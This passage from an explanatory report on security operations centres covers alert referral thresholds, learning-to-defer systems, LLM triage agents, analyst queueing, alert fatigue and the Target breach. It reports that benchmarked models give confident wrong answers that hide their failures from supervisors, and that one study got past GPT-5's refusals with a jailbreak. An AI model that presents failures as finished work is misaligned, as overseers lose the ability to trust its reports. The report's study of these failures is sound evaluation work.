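| Unfamiliar activity | The case resembles nothing in past data | A type of device that the firm installed yesterday |

A system may put the chance of an attack at 50% either because it has no useful evidence or because it has strong evidence on both sides. The first case needs more records, and the second needs someone to work out which source is wrong.

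When a search tool crashes, the result is easy to mistake for a search that found nothing, since both may leave a blank. The language model can also fail. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, a benchmark of incident analysis, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors on their tasks. It finished only when they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. A SOC can't rely on jailbreaks, so it has to treat a refusal as an exception.

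Limits on authority apply no matter how good the evidence is. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent that can read records but change nothing. The agent therefore can't wrongly isolate a machine, but it can still recommend closing an alert, and wrongly closing one may do more damage. (In a test of six alerts, the prototype found one more attack than a set of fixed rules did.) The impact of an action, by contrast, depends on when it is taken. Isolating the payroll server may be harmless on the 2nd of the month and very disruptive on the 28th.

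Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, point out that machine-learning systems often give wrong answers with high confidence in situations absent from their training data. A confidence check may therefore miss unfamiliar activity, so a system needs a separate test that measures how much a case differs from anything in its training data.

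### Confidence and consequence

Confidence is the system's estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. Consequence is what happens if the verdict is wrong. Suppose the system is 90% sure that the payroll server is under attack and 60% sure that a computer in a meeting room is. A rule based only on confidence might isolate the server automatically and refer the meeting-room alert to a person, which is probably the wrong way round. A rule based only on consequence would refer every alert about the payroll server, including those set off by its nightly backup.

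Even together, the two tests will miss some errors. An intruder who has the accountant's password and works from the accountant's own laptop during office hours may leave records that look normal. The system closes the alert without raising an exception because it rates the alert 99.99% likely to be harmless, the laptop is an ordinary one, and closing the alert breaks no rule.

### The cost rule

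C. K. Chow studied when a machine should decline to answer, first in a 1957 paper on character recognition and then in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and refusals. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version of Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of *c*, which is less than one half, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers no when it is below *c*, and declines in between. With *c* at 0.2, it answers only when one answer has a probability above 80%.

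A SOC needs a lopsided version because its two errors are far from equal. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Suppose that a review costs 1 unit, a missed attack costs 2,000 and a wrongful containment costs 200, and that reviewers catch 80% of the attacks they see. The expected costs are then

- closing the alert: 2,000*p*
- referring it: 1 + 0.2 × 2,000*p* = 1 + 400*p*
- containing the threat: 200(1 − *p*).

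Closing has a lower expected loss than referring when 2,000*p* < 1 + 400*p*, which means *p* is below 1/1,600. Containing has a lower expected loss than referring when 200(1 − *p*) < 1 + 400*p*, which means *p* is above 199/600, or about 0.33. The system should refer every case with *p* between these two values.

| Probability of attack | Close | Refer | Contain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
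| 1 in 3,000 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 199.93 | Close |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 3 | 199 | Refer |
| 1 in 11 | 182 | 37 | 182 | Refer |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 201 | 100 | Contain |

The second row is the example team's base rate. The system should therefore send an alert to a person when it has no evidence about it, and should close an alert only when evidence cuts the probability of attack to an eighth of the base rate. Closing an alert requires a 99.94% probability that it is harmless, but isolating a laptop requires only a 33% probability of an attack.

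Referring the cases a system is most unsure about is a poor rule, as the last two rows show. Uncertainty is greatest at 1 in 2, where the system should act without asking. Review is most valuable at 1 in 11, where closing and containing have the same expected loss and a reviewer reduces it by about 144 units. The best default for an unanswered request also switches from waiting to acting at 1 in 11.

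The thresholds change with the consequences of a mistake, even if the evidence stays the same. If wrongly isolating the payroll server costs 20,000 units and the other costs stay the same, *p* must be above 0.98 before the system should isolate the server without asking a person. A probability of 0.9 is therefore high enough to isolate a laptop without asking, but not the server.

The example team's averages fit the rule. Attacks make up 1 in 2,748 of the alerts that its system closes, 1 in 60 of those it refers to a person and 10 in 12 of those it contains. But some individual decisions could still be wrong. For example, the closed alerts might include 100 that each had a 1 in 200 chance of being an attack, which the system should have referred to a person.

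The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, the costs are known, and containment stops a real attack completely. It also assumes that reviewers never contain a harmless case and that an attack does no extra harm while it waits for review. The least safe assumption is that reviewers catch 80% of attacks, because they may catch fewer when they are tired or when attacks are rare. If they caught only 40%, the lower threshold would double to 1/800 and the upper one would fall to about 0.14, narrowing the range in which review is worthwhile. The cost of a review can also vary from one alert to the next, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

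### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose 600 alerts a day fall between the two thresholds, but the example team can review only 240. The system should rank them by how much a review would save and refer the top 240. For alerts less likely to be attacks, this saving is 1,600*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of an attack, so those with the highest probabilities go first. If the last alert referred has a probability of 1 in 400, that becomes the new lower threshold. Raising the cost of a review from 1 unit to 4 would have the same effect, since 4/1,600 is 1/400. The upper threshold falls only slightly, from 0.332 to 0.327.

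The system now closes 360 alerts a day that deserved a review. If their probability of attack averages 1 in 800, they include 0.45 attacks a day, of which reviewers would have caught 0.36, or about one every three days. Reviewing all 360 would cost 360 units and save 720. A manager can use this calculation to decide whether to hire, but can't make it if the system reports only how many alerts it referred. The threshold should also change with staffing, so the system might close an alert at night that it would have referred at noon. The alternative is to refer everything above 1/1,600 and let the queue grow, which has its own drawbacks.

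Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested a stricter threshold on a public stream of 487,156 alerts by raising the score at which a classifier flags an alert for attention. False alarms fell by 94%, from 9,532 to 536 per million harmless events, while missed attack alerts rose from 41 to 319. The stricter threshold therefore avoided about 16 false alarms for each extra missed alert. At the costs above, reviewers should be willing to read up to 1,600 alerts to find one attack, so this would be a terrible trade if every missed alert meant a missed attack. The harm is smaller than that because one attack usually sets off many alerts, and the team may catch it through another.

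### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, as if people were equally good at every case. In learning to defer, a model instead estimates from past decisions how likely a person is to be right about each kind of case. The system then hands over the cases that the person is more likely than the machine to get right.

In the cost rule, this means replacing the fixed 80% with *h*, the chance that a reviewer would recognise the attack in a given case. The lower threshold is then 1/(2,000*h*). Analysts who know the firm's suppliers may catch 95% of fake ones, so an alert of that kind merits review if the chance of an attack is at least 1 in 1,900. If they can recognise only 10% of attacks hidden in encrypted traffic, an alert of that kind merits review only if the chance is at least 1 in 200.

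Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add limits on people's time. One model estimates the chance that an application for a bank account is fraudulent. A second learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's quota. Assigning cases one at a time could send nearly all of them to the best analyst. Training for both models gives more weight to more harmful errors.

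In tests on synthetic applications with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts made mistakes according to a formula based on features of the case. Real people's errors are probably harder to learn, particularly if they depend on how long someone has been on shift.

Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier and the deferral model together. Joint training lets the classifier neglect the cases that people will handle, which works only while those people are available. If a SOC trained its system this way for a fully staffed day shift, the system would have to decide the cases it handles worst at night, when the analysts are away.

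Jalalvand and colleagues designed a deferral rule that keeps learning from analysts. Four classifiers vote on how severe an alert is, and a second model decides whether to accept the vote or ask an analyst. The analyst's answer is a reward or penalty that adjusts the model's later choices. The system also stores each answer and reuses it for identical alerts. The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work at about 400 alerts an hour, with one analyst available for reviews for 48 minutes of each hour.

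A plain confidence threshold can be a poor way to choose which alerts to refer. In one study, the comparison system referred an alert to a simulated analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. On one of the two datasets, 60% of the alerts it labelled critical were actually critical, compared with 62.4% for the classifiers without human help. The analyst was always right, so the fault lay in the choice of referrals. The classifiers probably agreed on many wrong labels, so those alerts were not referred.

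The adaptive version scored 100% on the same measure, but only for the alerts it reached. When the analyst's time ran out, 90% of all alerts, and 37% of those labelled critical, had not reached the deferral step. Including the critical alerts it missed lowers the score to about 86%, which is still a large improvement. A real analyst would also make mistakes, and the system would repeat them from its store of past answers whenever an identical alert arrived. Feedback on referred cases also doesn't help the system correct its handling of attacks that it confidently closed, because no one reviews those decisions.

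### Whether language-model agents know when to escalate

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM system and drew 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them from the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, chose what evidence to search for, and then either dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

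They compared five ways of organising the work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest made up to three searches and answered in one pass. Another used each result to choose the next search, and a third ran that process three times and took a majority vote. The remaining two reviewed their own verdicts, one by criticising them and the other by writing and answering questions to check them.

The simplest approach had the lowest miss rate, dismissing 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text per alert. Self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected. One approach corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

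The agents handled missing evidence especially badly. The approach that let each result guide the next search dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across all five approaches, 1,148 investigations found nothing and ended in dismissal, and 211 of these, or 18%, involved attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so dismissing alerts at random would have worked about as well. The agents treated an empty search as proof that the alert was harmless, when they should have treated it as missing data and looked elsewhere or asked a person.

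Disagreement between the approaches is a useful warning. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by at least one of the five approaches would have missed only 26 of the 225 attack alerts (11.6%) and sent 27% of all alerts to analysts. It would also have had to investigate every alert five times.

Tsegai and colleagues built a better system, AIDA, to address these failures. One agent gathers evidence and gives a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or orders more searches. AIDA dismisses an alert only after finding positive evidence that the activity is harmless or searching thoroughly. On the same alerts, it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It cost about 11 cents an alert.

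The debate between agents seems to have contributed little to catching attacks. The third agent overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms, and never reversed the first agent's dismissal of a real attack. In a smaller test, the first agent working alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. The improvement probably came from better search and from not treating an empty result as an answer. The debate is still useful for correcting false alarms. In one of the 31 overturned verdicts, the first agent had classified a run of ordinary email logins as an attack with a confidence of 0.95.

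The test was also easier than it sounds, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA, although choosing the rules would have required knowing in advance which alerts were attacks. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts. It did better in a second scenario with more varied attacks, where it caught 19 of 20. All three agents agreed on the one miss, so checking for disagreement would not have revealed it.

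GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and later models triage more accurately. Jajodia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 135 alerts, each with a recording of the relevant network traffic. It recognised 52 of 55 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts. But the model didn't have to work out where to look. It also had to call each alert true or false, so the test couldn't show whether it would have asked for help on the three attacks it missed.

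The other part of their benchmark comes closer to answering that question. It has 229 questions about 25 incidents and separates visible failures, such as giving up or running out of turns, from confident wrong answers.

| Model | Gave up | Ran out of turns | Wrong answer | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 0.4% | 19.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 0.44% | 3.92% | 14.94% | 77% |
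| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4% | 0% | 23.6% | 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.61% | 5.22% | 11.47% | 63% |

A model that gives up has in effect raised an exception. GPT-5 fails less than half as often as GPT-4o, but it almost never gives up, so a larger share of its failures look like finished work. The newer Claude model does not show the same shift. Most failures from both newer models would look like ordinary answers, and might not reach a supervisor at all.

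### Miscalibrated confidence and drift

The cost rule works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated. For example, of the alerts it rates as 5% likely to be attacks, about 5 in 100 should be attacks. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

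Raw scores are often not probabilities. In the experiments by Ndichu and colleagues, the best cut-off for flagging an alert was a score of 0.0027 on one dataset and about 0.000006 on the other. A team that read a score of 0.5 as an even chance would have been badly wrong on both. The confidence figures that a language model states in its text, such as 0.90 and 0.95, are far too coarse for a decision that depends on the difference between 99.9% and 99.94%.

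Checking calibration at that level takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1 in 1,600 of its closed alerts, the example team would have to re-examine about 4,800 of them, chosen at random, and find no attack. That is nearly two days' worth of closures, and the reviewers would have to recognise every attack they saw.

A threshold can also go out of date because of drift, a change in the activity that a system sees, such as when the firm adopts new software or attackers change their methods. Ndichu and colleagues chose a strict threshold because it kept at least 95% of the attack alerts in past data. Later data from the same source contained weeks of quiet and then a 47-minute burst of attacks. On that data, the classifier missed 22,273 attack alerts, compared with 3,280 at its original threshold.

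Nobody knows whether an alert is a real attack when it arrives, so the system monitors the classifier's scores. When the average score shifts by more than a set amount, the system sends analysts a batch of alerts to label and then updates the classifier. The batches total a few hundred alerts over the whole stream. Half of each batch comes from alerts near the classifier's decision threshold and half from those with the highest scores. False alarms fell by 43% on one dataset and 21% on the other, but on the first dataset the share of attacks caught, averaged over periods with attacks, also fell by about ten percentage points. When analysts labeled randomly chosen alerts after the same kind of shift, the updated classifier flagged nearly every harmless event in the second dataset.

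A shift in scores is only a hint that the threat has changed. A new backup program can also cause one, and an attack that looks like normal work may not change the scores at all.

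## What the exception queue looks like at volume

The example team's exception queue, the list of cases waiting for a person, receives 240 cases a day, or ten an hour. Four of the 240 are attacks. Whether an analyst finds those four in time depends on the other cases in the queue and on how long each case waits.

### What fills the queue

Logs from a working SOC are better evidence on this than surveys, but few organisations share them. One that did is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois with a nine-member SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022. They tried to establish why each of 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months had fired. During those months, software was also blocking some hostile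 addresses without an analyst's approval.

| Cause of the alert | All alerts | Left after automatic blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that failed | 27.4% | 0% |
| Harmless activity that matched a rule | 48.9% | 57% |
| Unexplained | 23.7% | 43% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Alerts a day | 24,965 | 13,764 |

The right-hand column shows the published totals minus the blocked alerts. It contains no failed attacks because the researchers counted an alert as a failed attack only if the software had blocked it, so other failed attacks are probably among the unexplained alerts. The software removed the nearly half of alerts that were easiest to explain, so the share that nobody could explain rose from 24% to 43%. Automation is likely to have a similar effect in any SOC, because it mostly settles cases that an analyst would also have settled quickly.

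A benign trigger is harmless activity that correctly matches a rule. At the supercomputing centre, 2.7 million alerts came from outside specialists the centre had hired to test its defences. Another 1.4 million fired because partner organisations ran websites on the centre's machines, which looks much like a hijacked server. About 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitor had failed to record something. Those notices are harmless in themselves, but an analyst may need the missing records for the next case.

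Many benign triggers are easy to dismiss only for someone who knows the organisation. The most persistent "attacker" in the logs, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking software. Even with two SOC analysts helping the researchers sort the alerts, almost a quarter remained unexplained.

Interviews support this. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% is one analyst's estimate, and the paper attributes it mostly to benign triggers, where legitimate activity sets off an alarm, rather than to faulty tools. One SOC had a customer that sold fold-down tables. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, and the SOC could not safely turn the rule off. Another SOC wasted effort investigating a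 surge of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a newly installed security tool. Analysts who serve government clients sometimes lack the clearance to see the network diagram that would settle a case.

Duplicates account for much of the rest. The 0.01% of alerts that came from successful attacks amounts to 1,114 over 578 days, but only three attacks produced them, and one of those produced 1,101. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four never reached the queue because they set off no relevant network alert. The centre learned of them from account owners or other parties.

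### Published volumes

Most published counts of daily alerts come from companies that sell tools for reducing them, and the counts disagree. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey, commissioned by the vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) reports a survey for another vendor, Prophet Security, in which the average was 960 alerts a day, with 40% uninvestigated, and companies with at least 20,000 employees averaged 3,181. Prophet Security's next survey, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, found a mean near 1,000 but a median of about 100. A few very large organisations therefore raise the averages, and the example team, with 3,000 alerts a day, is more like one of them than like a typical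 SOC.

"Investigated" also has no fixed meaning. Ponemon's average organisation has seven people handling alerts, so each would investigate about 230 a day and spend roughly two minutes on each one. Prophet Security's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average.

Figures can also be hard to trace to their source. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, states that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated and cites the institute's 2025 survey of SOCs. That figure does not appear in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the edition of the survey sponsored by the software company Elastic.

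### Four attacks in 240

The example team's system handles 92% of alerts by itself, yet only one in 60 of the cases it hands over is an attack. The reason is the base rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the argument in 2000 with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. For the example team, the probability that a referred case is an attack is

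P(attack | referred) = P(attack) × P(referred | attack) / P(referred).

The system refers 4 of the 15 attacks, or 27%, and 236 of the 2,985 harmless alerts, or 7.9%. The formula becomes

(0.005 × 0.267) / (0.005 × 0.267 + 0.995 × 0.079) = 0.017, or 1 in 60.

An attack is more than three times as likely as a harmless alert to reach a person. But there are 199 harmless alerts for every attack, so even though only a small percentage of them reach the queue, they far outnumber the attacks there.

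Axelsson's example was a small network that produced a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from two intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on no more than one in 100,000 harmless entries. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of all alarms would be real. Catching more of the intrusions barely raises that share, which depends mainly on the number of false alarms.

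Better automation can lower the proportion of attacks in the queue. The example team's system automatically contains ten of the day's attacks, leaving analysts with the four it could not recognise among 240 cases, or one in 60. If it also referred those ten to analysts, the queue would hold 14 attacks in 250 cases, or one in 18.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false, and thought even that optimistic. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that operators would already have lost trust in the alarm at that rate, though he noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. To get down to half, the example team's system would have to refer only four harmless alerts a day instead of 236.

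Referrals can still be justified when few of them are attacks. At the costs assumed for the referral thresholds, a case is worth reading even if the chance of an attack is only 1 in 1,600. An exception is also a request for a judgement, unlike an alarm, which signals that something is wrong. But an analyst on the example team meets an attack only about once every two shifts, and people detect rare events poorly even when they have plenty of time.

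The number of cases also falls more than the work does. At 15 minutes each, all 3,000 alerts would take 750 hours a day, or about 94 eight-hour shifts, and the 240 exceptions would take 60 hours, or 7.5 shifts. But the quick cases are no longer in the queue. If the remaining ones take 45 minutes each, about the median for a thorough investigation in Prophet Security's survey, they need 22.5 shifts. The system would then have removed 92% of the alerts but only 76% of the work.

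### How long a case waits

An analyst team can have enough time for all its cases and still leave them waiting, because cases arrive irregularly. A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician who worked for the Copenhagen telephone company, developed the standard way to calculate the wait in the early 20th century. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per hour, μ the number that one analyst can finish per hour and *c* the number of analysts. The workload is *a* = λ/μ, which is the number of analysts whom the cases would keep busy without a break. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new case finds every analyst occupied:

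C = B / (S + B), where B = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

and S is the sum of *a*^*k* / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The average wait is C / (*c*μ − λ).

The example team receives ten exceptions an hour, and each takes 15 minutes, so μ is 4 and *a* is 2.5. With three analysts, B is 15.625 and S is 6.625. C is therefore 0.70, and the average wait is 0.70 / (12 − 10) hours, or 21 minutes.

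| Exceptions an hour | Analysts | Time spent busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 83% | 21 minutes | 27% |
| 10 | 4 | 63% | 3 minutes | 2% |
| 15 | 4 | 94% | 52 minutes | 53% |
| 15 | 3 | 100% | No stable average; the backlog grows by 3 an hour | Eventually all |

The last column uses CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. With three analysts, more than a quarter of cases would still be unread by the time an average intruder reached a second machine.

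A fourth analyst cuts the wait by a factor of more than six because the wait depends on spare capacity. Ten cases arrive an hour and three analysts can finish 12, so adding a fourth raises the spare capacity from two cases an hour to six. It also lowers the share of time analysts are busy from 83% to 63%. The extra idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager might see it as waste and think three analysts well matched to the work.

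The wait is just as sensitive to how long each case takes. If the average handling time rises from 15 minutes to 17, the average wait with three analysts rises from 21 minutes to about 91. At 18 minutes, the analysts can finish only ten cases an hour, and the queue never reaches a stable length. A harder mix of cases could easily add three minutes to the average handling time.

There is little evidence for the 15-minute figure. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes a test in which two researchers working as junior analysts in a university SOC handled eight real tickets both by hand and with a language-model assistant. By hand, the tickets took between 9 and 18 minutes. The second attempt at a ticket was easier because the researcher already knew it, so first attempts give a fairer comparison. They averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with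 the assistant. At 10 minutes a case, the average wait with three analysts would be about 2 minutes, slightly shorter than if a fourth were hired instead. But the researchers built the assistant themselves, and the tickets were routine, many of them ones that an automated SOC would never refer to a person.

### Why bursts break the formula

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times follow a particular distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. It also assumes that any analyst can take any case, that analysts work on one case at a time and never take breaks, that the oldest case goes first, and that no case leaves the queue unread. A SOC violates all of these to some extent, but the assumption of independence matters most because one event often sets off many alerts.

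Yang and colleagues reconstructed such a burst. At 03:42 on November 10, 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later the server began scanning other machines. It had set off 1,100 alerts by 07:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off. The intruder's own address had set off one. An average machine on that network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours.

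A much smaller burst would disrupt the example team. If 30 related exceptions arrive at once, three analysts need about 15 hours to bring the queue back to normal, because they can finish only two more cases an hour than usually arrive. Four analysts need about five hours. During that time, unrelated cases wait behind the burst. An intruder who knows this can set off a burst in one part of the network and work quietly in another.

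Real attacks also take analysts away from the queue. In the 107 incident reports that named the people involved, 65% of attacks needed at least two analysts. If two of the example team's three analysts respond to an attack, the third can finish only four of the ten cases that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by six an hour while the intruder is active.

An average of ten an hour also doesn't show the difference between day and night. At the supercomputing centre, attacks began more often outside working hours, but the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, especially between eight and ten in the morning. It discovered the fewest on Sundays and the most on Mondays. The SOC was staffed around the clock, with fewer people at night.

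### Which case comes next

When cases have to wait, the order in which analysts read them determines which attacks they find late or miss. Most SOCs combine several of the rules below.

| Rule | When it works well | Which attacks get through |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | The queue is short | A fast attack that arrives behind a backlog |
| Highest risk first | The risk scores are accurate | An attack with a low score |
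| Group related cases | One event sets off many alerts | An attack grouped with harmless activity |
| Close cases after a time limit | Old cases no longer matter | Any attack that nobody reaches in time |

Reading the oldest case first guarantees that somebody eventually reads every case, if the team can keep up. But this order doesn't account for the intervention window, so a possible theft of payroll data can wait behind 20 cases about out-of-date software that could safely wait an hour.

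Reading the riskiest cases first makes the others wait longer and leaves the average wait unchanged. Suppose the system marks one in five exceptions as high risk. With three analysts and ten exceptions an hour, high-risk cases wait about 4 minutes on average and the others about 25, while the overall average is still 21. At 15 exceptions an hour, which is more than they can handle, the three analysts would read every high-risk case but leave a quarter of the low-risk ones unread indefinitely. Some of those unread cases will be attacks, because the risk scores come from the same system that could not decide the cases.

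The rarity of a machine's combination of alerts may be a better score than the severity that a tool assigns. Yang and colleagues scored each machine by how unusual its alerts were for the network that day, and all three successful attacks in the later period stood out clearly. Three attacks are too few to show that the method works in general. Machines that someone had just reconfigured without telling the SOC would also stand out.

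Grouping is the best way to handle a burst of alerts. Grouping the 1,101 alerts from the database attack by machine would have produced two cases. But a group can hide details of the alerts inside it. To save space, the supercomputing centre's monitor combined the scans from each address into a single alert and left out the list of machines scanned. The alerts included only 18,115 targets, and the researchers had to search separate connection records to find all 69,356. The centre deletes those records after two years. Grouping also makes mistakes more serious, because an analyst who closes one case may be closing several hundred alerts.

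A time limit keeps the queue short by closing cases that nobody has read. In the overload of 15 cases an hour with three analysts, one in five would expire. If the analysts read the oldest cases first under a four-hour limit, each case they opened would be nearly four hours old and about to expire. A team with a time limit should therefore read the riskiest or newest cases first. It should also record expired cases as unreviewed, because listing them as closed makes an overloaded team appear to be keeping up.

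A team can reasonably group the cases, rank the groups by risk, and set aside part of each shift for old cases with low scores. Without that reserved time, the team would have no way to learn that its scores were wrong.

### Alert fatigue and staffing

Alert fatigue is the loss of care and attention in people who have to handle too many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of it: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue begins when any of these exceeds a limit set by the SOC. The fall in accuracy is the most direct measure and the hardest to obtain, because someone has to know the correct decisions. Most of the evidence for it comes from analysts' own reports.

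Overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming the list by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's own scores, according to Ndichu and colleagues. These habits are understandable, because when 15 cases an hour reach three analysts, the team can keep up only by spending less than 12 minutes on each, whatever the case needs. The backlog then disappears from the statistics, but the hurried analysts make errors that nobody counts.

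The usual performance measures encourage this. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC measure for ten years in a row. Interviewees in SOCs that serve outside customers described the opposite error, passing on almost everything suspicious for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine. That moves the overload into the customer's queue.

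Few SOCs have the people to shorten the wait. In the 2025 SANS survey, a typical SOC had ten full-time staff, and 79% of SOCs operated around the clock. The example team's exceptions need 420 hours of work a week. Ten people on 40-hour weeks provide 400 hours, even if none of them takes a holiday, investigates an incident or maintains a tool. Keeping three analysts on duty at all times takes about 13 people. Adding a fourth, which cuts the average wait from 21 minutes to 3, takes about four more.

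When 444 practitioners were asked about their main challenge in the 2026 survey, the most common answer was a lack of skilled staff, although only 14% chose it. Of the 69 security leaders surveyed, 59% said that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of practitioners. Both figures are opinions, and the group of leaders is small. Turnover probably harms a SOC beyond the lost hours, because an analyst who leaves takes away the knowledge of who owns which scanner.

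### Target, 2013

The best-known case of alerts that led to no action is the theft of customer data from Target, an American retailer, in late 2013. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, relies on press reports and outside experts because Target had not finished its own investigation.

The intruders used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter Target's network on November 12. By the end of the month, they had installed software on most of the tills that copied card details as customers paid. Around November 28, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers. On November 30, the intruders installed a second program to send the stolen data out of the network, and a detection tool from the company FireEye raised an urgent alert about the same server. The tool raised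 more alerts when the intruders updated the program on December 2 and 3. It had also identified the outside servers that would receive the data.

The intruders began sending data out on December 2. Target's executives testified that they did not know of the theft until the US Department of Justice contacted the company on December 12. The intruders took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

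FireEye's tool could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, since SOCs that see many false alarms do not trust software to act on alarms. Target's staff were in the loop, so the program stayed in place when they did not respond, which was the wrong default for a server that handled stolen card data.

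The Target case is weaker evidence of alert fatigue than its fame suggests. The Senate staff wrote only that employees might have taken the alert for a false positive if the tool raised alarms often. The alert's label, "malware.binary", gave them almost no information. The report doesn't give the number of alerts Target received or how many were false. A long queue doesn't explain the outcome either, because according to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The analysts in Bangalore had done what a supervisor of an automated system is supposed to do. Grouping the alerts might have helped in Minneapolis, since two separate products had flagged the same server within about two days, and the two alerts together were stronger evidence than either alone.

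## Watching for events that rarely happen

The cost rule for referrals assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. That figure looks optimistic for the example team's queue, where only one case in 60 is an attack, because of two well-documented effects. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare than when they are common, and it is present from the start of a watch. A rest can reverse the vigilance decrement but not the prevalence effect, because attacks are just as rare when the analyst returns.

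### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job, which he described in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for designers of tank crews' work, says that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. In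 later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, observers also waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call worsened their performance overall, but their detection improved sharply when it came. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, because *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Warning observers that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals did not help either.

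The closest equivalent to Mackworth's task in a SOC is watching a live list of the system's automatic actions, where there is usually nothing to do. Mackworth's curve may not apply to an analyst who spends 15 minutes investigating each exception, because that is a different kind of work. The prevalence effect is the greater worry for these investigations.

### When targets are rare

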